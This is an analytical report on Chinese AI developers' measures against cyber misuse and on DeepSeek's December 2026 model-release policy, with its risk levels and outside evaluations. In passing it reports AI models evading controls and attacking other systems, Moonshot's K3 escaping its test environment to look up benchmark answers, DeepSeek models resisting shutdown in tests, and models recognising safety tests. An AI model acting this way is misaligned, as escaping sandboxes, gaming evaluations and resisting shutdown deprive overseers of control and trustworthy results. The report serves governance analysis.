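Even a company that nobody had consulted had reason to expect rules. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts were warning in July of an imminent shift in how Beijing treated open weights. In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping had called that summer for security and control as well as openness, and that Beijing had not decided how to balance them. A developer that planned to keep publishing weights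 could protect its freedom to do so by showing that it could police itself.

**Misuse by hackers.** Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Their disclosure concerned a different developer's model. It came too late to have prompted Z.ai's reviews and probably too late to have influenced Moonshot's training, though the companies may have known of similar misuse earlier.

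Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had evaded controls and attacked other organisations' systems. Moonshot had a more direct warning in August, when its own model, K3, got out of the British test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Nearly all the companies' measures came after these incidents, and Moonshot and Tencent had time to change their training. Z.ai had less time before its August release, but a two-week review could easily have followed the July attack.

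The companies' own progress may have mattered as much as the incidents. On Moonshot's test, the share of tasks its models solved rose from a third to nine tenths in about three months. Huawei's Xu had predicted that Chinese developers would share the Americans' concerns as their own models grew stronger, and Moonshot's figures fit that prediction well.

**Commercial reasons** explain Alibaba's choice best, since customers have to pay Alibaba to use a closed flagship model. They can't explain why Moonshot and Tencent still promised to publish weights, but they may explain why the two companies wanted to look responsible. Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) relays reports that Moonshot had raised money at a valuation of about 50 billion dollars and might list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Moonshot also faced American accusations that it had used banned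 Nvidia chips and distilled an Anthropic model. A cyberattack carried out with Kimi would have been especially damaging to the company at that time.

The London statement addressed exactly this risk and came before all of these measures, so it could have influenced them. Z.ai's measures most closely match the signers' requests for early help for defenders and a delay before open release. But security researchers routinely warn an organisation before they publish a flaw in its software, so Z.ai could have done the same without the statement. Moonshot and Tencent removed data, which the signers had proposed only for biology.

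The companies' reported reasons don't mention the scientists. Moonshot cited the frontier of cyber capability and the needs of defenders, and Tencent cited the risks of the abilities themselves. They didn't mention the export draft either, so the omission alone doesn't rule out the scientists' influence. But a company has a reason to hide that it is acting out of fear of a regulator, whereas it would lose nothing by crediting a Turing Award winner and might gain some prestige.

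The pattern across companies gives little support to the idea that the scientists speak for them. Z.ai, ByteDance and StepFun had staff who had signed a dialogue statement by 2025, but only Z.ai is among the companies that reduced their models' hacking ability. Three of the six developers without a signer reduced it too. Nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and Ding and Anderson did not set out to survey all of them.

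The timing therefore fits the summer's incidents and the rapid growth in the models' abilities better than it fits the published draft. The companies, especially Tencent and Alibaba, were probably also influenced by the expectation of new rules. In early November an official at China's main economic planning body said the agency was speeding up safety standards for AI developers, so the pressure was still growing when Tencent released Hy4.

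### What the measures cost

Whether these acts count as costly signals depends on what each company gave up, and on whether a careless company would have minded.

| Company | What it gave up | What it kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Two weeks and the staff time for reviews and warnings | Full release of a very capable model |
| Moonshot | 9.5 points on its own hacking test, and the cost of measuring the difference | Coding scores close to the best American model's |
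| Tencent | Some usefulness to security professionals | Open release and a reputation for caution |
| Alibaba | Downloads and goodwill among developers | Control over the model and income from access |

Moonshot and Tencent gave up little by reducing their models' hacking ability, because few customers buy a general model to write exploits. But a model that knows little about reverse engineering is less help in an emergency like the one at Hugging Face, and a company that wanted to sell to defenders would notice the loss.

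Keeping weights closed may be expensive for Alibaba, whose market position depends partly on many people downloading Qwen. Nearly six in ten senior executives at large companies plan to use more of the cheaper open-weight models over the next year, according to a Capgemini survey reported in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Revolut, a British digital bank, cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. Yet a developer might accept losing such users in order to charge the rest, whether or not it worried about hackers.

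The expected rules make all these signals weaker evidence that a company is careful. In the invented group of 40 careful and 60 careless companies, suppose that 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones would remove hacking data with no sign of regulation. Then 32 of the 44 companies that removed it, or 73%, would be careful. If a ban seemed likely and 60% of the careless companies removed the data to stay out of trouble, only 32 of 68, or 47%, would be careful. Z.ai's reviews are a little more informative because they came before the draft, although Z.ai could also see that rules were coming.

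Moonshot's published aim may prove more useful than its 9.5 points. It constrains the company a little, because rivals and journalists can cite it if a later Kimi model becomes the best hacking tool anyone can download. But an aim is a weak commitment, and Moonshot measures its compliance on a private test.

The measures also protect the public less than their names suggest. Someone with the equipment can retrain an open model on the material its developer removed. For this reason, the South China Morning Post doubted that the solution would last, according to Infobae. Xiaojian Li, founder of the testing group Fangcun AI, called data removal a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

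DeepSeek is not on Ding and Anderson's list of companies that held back, although hackers had reportedly used its model in 14 countries. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash did better on Moonshot's hacking test than the released version of K3.1 Pro. Because V4.1 Flash was already available, Moonshot's reduction of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability could do little to keep such skills from attackers.

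## DeepSeek's release policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published its rules for releasing models in a 12-page summary on its website's transparency page. A release policy sets out which models a company will release, how, and after which tests. DeepSeek issued its policy in its own name, so there is no question whether the author was authorized to speak for the company. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly kept control through the autumn's fundraising, so the policy is probably good evidence of what he was willing to promise.

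DeepSeek had already described itself as "adhering to an open-source approach", and the policy keeps to that. The company argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect models, keep users' data under local control and reduce dependence on a single supplier. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) quotes a passage in which DeepSeek says the question is usually through which channel and on what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

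### From test results to a decision

The fullest press account is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). DeepSeek assesses four "systemic risks": cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, meaning changing people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale through persuasion or deception.

In each area, the testers assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the second question matters because a model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so differs from one that does it readily.

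DeepSeek assesses open weights separately from its website and its API, the paid connection through which other programs use a model. It can filter conversations on its own service, but the filters aren't included with the weights, so it tests models it may release openly with the filters off. In the *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek had rated its filtered service as safer than the model alone. Under the new policy, that higher rating would not count towards a decision to publish weights.

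An attacker can still do more than the test as described, which removes the filters around the model but leaves in place the refusals DeepSeek trained into it. Someone with the weights can often remove those refusals with further training.

DeepSeek then compares the model with its competitors and assigns it to one of three levels.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
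|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, approval by the ethics committee, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

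"Frontier" here means the most capable models of any kind, most of which are closed. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek sets the level separately for each risk area, so a model with a modest overall ranking could still reach L3 for hacking alone.

A red-line analysis compares the risk that remains after all safeguards with the most risk DeepSeek will accept. The difference is the safety margin. At L3, the company may not publish the weights unless its staff have found such a margin and recorded it internally. They also estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, how much the model adds to existing dangers, and how it adds to them cumulatively.

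If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can pause, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). Moonshot had removed only part of a dangerous ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies. Members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and they invite outside experts when they see a need.

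### Thresholds that move with competitors

Suppose DeepSeek has finished a new model and scores its dangerous abilities in each area from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Strongest model of any kind | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 72 | 65 | 88 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological threats | 40 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
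| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

The model beats every open competitor at hacking, so DeepSeek has to carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval before it can publish the weights. A week later, a rival publishes an open model that scores 78 for hacking. DeepSeek's model still scores 72 and is as useful to a criminal as before, but it now belongs in L1 in every area, so the company can publish it without the analysis or the approval.

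The same thing can happen at the top. A model that scores 90 for hacking would start in L3, fall to L2 when a closed competitor reached 95, and fall to L1 when someone published an open model at 92. Levels would hardly ever rise, because nobody can recall published weights, so the strongest open model stays available. A company that dislikes its model's level can therefore wait for it to fall.

A reasonable argument for this design is that if hackers can already download a model that scores 78, one that scores 72 gives them little they lacked. The argument is weaker if the new model is much cheaper to run or has weaker refusals. It also looks weaker when several developers reason this way. Moonshot compares its open models with closed ones that have been public for at least three months. In the example, it could publish the model that scores 78 because closed models had reached 88. DeepSeek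 could then release a model that scores 77 at L1. Both companies would have followed their own rules, but the score of the best hacking tool anyone can download would have risen from 65 to 78.

A fixed red line could stop this, but DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only for models rated L2 or higher. If the strongest open model had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker model that had also crossed it would count as L1. DeepSeek's general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk should still apply if someone at the company notices the risk.

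Western safety policies rely more on fixed descriptions of danger. METR found that every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds, such as a given level of help with biological weapons. The contrast isn't complete, because OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The choice of tests could move a model by two levels. The version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released in August scored 83.3 on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding and reproducing software flaws, against 83.1 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, according to the Korean site OhmyNews. If Fable 5 were the frontier reference and CyberGym the only test, V4 Pro would be in L3. It would be in L1 based on Concordia AI's November tests of the same version, in which its dangerous abilities ranked below those of the leading open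 and closed models in all five areas covered, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026).

A developer has reason to advertise a model using benchmarks on which it does well, and to assign its risk level using ones on which it does badly, since those make it look less dangerous. NIST's testers found that V4 did worse on some benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report, including one for hacking, than on those the company had featured. The testers had committed to their set of tests in advance so that they could not pick them based on the results. DeepSeek could do the same for its risk levels, and publishing the list would make the classification much more believable.

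DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash gives some idea of how often L2 might apply. It beat the released Kimi models on Moonshot's hacking test, and it beat Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on an Israeli company's hacking test. On those results, it would probably have needed the committee's approval, but DeepSeek published the weights before announcing the policy.

### Where the ideas came from

DeepSeek reportedly says that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement in frontier safety and on an emerging international discussion. That discussion includes the statements that Andrew Yao and his colleagues signed, as well as the Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks of American companies. Press accounts of the policy mention none of the scientists' statements by name, and the policy's choice of risks is better evidence of what its drafters read.

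The closest match is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers can use the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess.

| DeepSeek's policy, 2026 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Scientists' red lines, Beijing, 2024 |
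|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Cyber offence | Autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses |
| Chemical and biological threats | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Substantial help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Harmful manipulation | Harmful manipulation | No equivalent |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Unapproved self-copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, and misleading designers or regulators |

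The third row is the most informative. The Beijing signers were concerned about models that mislead their own designers and regulators, but they set no red line on manipulating the public, so DeepSeek's drafters could not have got that item from them.

Smaller details support the same conclusion. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, and the Act ties it to a model's "high-impact capabilities". DeepSeek writes of "high-impact dual-use capabilities", according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. Under the code, developers should consider what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and leave a safety margin. They should also guard against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and model theft, and DeepSeek promises protection against the same three things in the same order. The code also provides for publishing a summary of a company's framework, and DeepSeek published a summary.

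The code can also reduce the work required for a model that is no riskier than an existing one, and DeepSeek's L1 follows the same reasoning. But the code generally requires the existing model to have gone through a full risk assessment. DeepSeek doesn't seem to require this of the open model it uses for comparison, so a rival's careless release could lower the requirements for DeepSeek's next model.

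A second likely source is a Chinese one, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Like DeepSeek's policy, it pairs biological with chemical risks and leaves out nuclear ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's report on the tests it ran under the framework's first version, bases its analysis on where a model is deployed, who might misuse it and what it can do. DeepSeek similarly considers a model's available resources and setting alongside its abilities.

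According to *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (数码风物志, 2026), DeepSeek drew on version 2.0 of the framework. The article carries a notice that AI generated it from public information, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters consulted. The claim is plausible, though, because DeepSeek was a client of Concordia AI at the time. If true, some of the European vocabulary may also have reached DeepSeek through Concordia.

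DeepSeek probably set up the committee because of Chinese regulation. Rules on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, require organisations doing sensitive AI research to set up an ethics committee with at least seven members and a chair, and call for members from outside the organisation. DeepSeek's committee looks looser, since its members are staff and it invites outsiders when needed.

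Others had also discussed making openness depend on a model's risk. *Beyond the Binary* (February 2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when to publish the weights of advanced models and proposed a tiered approach based on risk assessment. DeepSeek's promise not to release a model with unacceptable risk resembles the Seoul text, which the company never signed, and goes further than the domestic pledge it did sign.

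### Whether European law explains the policy

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and secure the model. Releasing a model's weights openly does not exempt its developer from these duties. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining such developers in August 2026, four months before DeepSeek published its policy.

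It is uncertain whether DeepSeek's models cross the threshold of 10^25 operations, because the company had not disclosed the computing power used to train V4, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. OhmyNews reports that V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, of which about 49 billion are active at a time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data, or about 290 billion operations per token. At that rate, the model would reach the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. That is about 2.3 times the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, its 2024 flagship, though V4 Pro would need less data if later training used a lot of computing power. A company in that position would be wise to prepare for the European rules.

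European law therefore explains the policy's vocabulary and list of risks better than the scientists' statements do. It explains the motive less well, because anyone writing a frontier safety policy can start from the European text. METR did so in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain model document based mainly on the code. A Chinese engineer with no interest in selling to Europe could have done the same.

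The Chinese government was also pressing the issue. In November it warned that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control, which could threaten humanity's survival, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). Webster wrote in August that observers had expected Beijing to force a more closed system since R1 appeared. A published policy gives officials some reason to leave the decision to DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's October report of misuse had also made it awkward for the company to have no public rules.

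These explanations predict somewhat different things. If European law was the main reason, DeepSeek should sign the code or start dealing with the EU's AI Office, and Chinese developers with many European customers should publish similar documents. If Beijing was the main reason, the other large developers should follow within months, regardless of their sales in Europe.

The scientists may still have had some influence. DeepSeek's policy comes closer to the release thresholds that the London signers asked for than anything else a Chinese developer has published. But the signers wanted governments and developers to agree on the thresholds, particularly those for hacking ability, and DeepSeek set its own.

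### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't see most of what matters in the policy. DeepSeek chooses the reference models and the tests, assigns the level, sets the red lines and records the margin in its own files. The committee that approves a release includes the teams that built the model and want to ship it. Neither 程 nor 刘 names any of its members. If DeepSeek published the weights of an L3 model, customers would have to trust its claim that a margin existed.

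DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card should confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, list the risks covered, summarise the results, including any from outside testers, and explain why the company released it. This is more than DeepSeek offered with V3.2 in 2025.

DeepSeek had also paid Concordia AI for an outside evaluation shortly before it published the policy. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia did all the testing and interpretation itself, DeepSeek had no say over the findings, and the two had agreed on the fee beforehand, so it didn't depend on the results.

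The testers found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its creators, and that the August version was substantially safer than April's. In some tests the model resisted being shut down, as V4.1 Flash had in Fangcun AI's tests a month earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that the safety gains depended on safeguards that a skilled attacker could bypass.

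These terms are good, and a company that wanted only praise would have been unwise to accept them. Some conflict of interest remains, because Concordia makes its money advising AI companies and may want DeepSeek's next contract. The test also came more than three months after the model's release, too late to affect the decision to release it. An outside test would be more useful if DeepSeek had to commission it before publishing weights at L2 or L3, but the policy doesn't seem to require that.

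Concordia is also the closest known link between DeepSeek and the circle of signers, because its head, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai dialogue's statement. That connection gives him, at most, access to the company. DeepSeek isn't unusual in using an outside reviewer. Tencent had used Fangcun and the Israeli-American start-up Alice to review Hy4, and Concordia had worked with Z.ai in September, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Cheng Yuan, who leads Concordia's work on safety and governance, said that third-party independence was key to trust in the results.

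A Fudan University study in late November found that leading Chinese and Western models, including DeepSeek's, could recognise safety tests. Even honest tests can therefore miss how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. This limit most affects the second question in DeepSeek's policy, whether a model tends to use a dangerous ability.

The conditions the press describes also concern release, so they might not have prevented an accident like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. The policy calls for managing risk throughout a model's life, but the published levels take effect only when DeepSeek wants to release a model.

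Chinese reporters were cautious about how well the policy would work. 刘 doubted whether companies would strictly enforce safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. 程 wanted to know whether DeepSeek would keep running the tests without filters, how it would quantify the safety margin, and whether it could contain problems that appear after a release.

At L3, the policy conflicts with DeepSeek's commercial interests. DeepSeek became popular because companies could run its models on their own machines. If it kept its best model closed, customers with confidential data might move to Alibaba's or Moonshot's open models, as Inc. Russia points out, though others would have to pay DeepSeek for access. The promise has cost the company nothing so far, because when it published the policy, it had not withheld any model under it.

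A refusal to publish weights would also be hard to interpret, since DeepSeek could cite safety for a decision it made to earn more money. Withholding a model from its website and API as well would be much stronger evidence that safety was the reason. Otherwise, the first things to check are the model card of its next release and whether the results are published on the same day as the weights.
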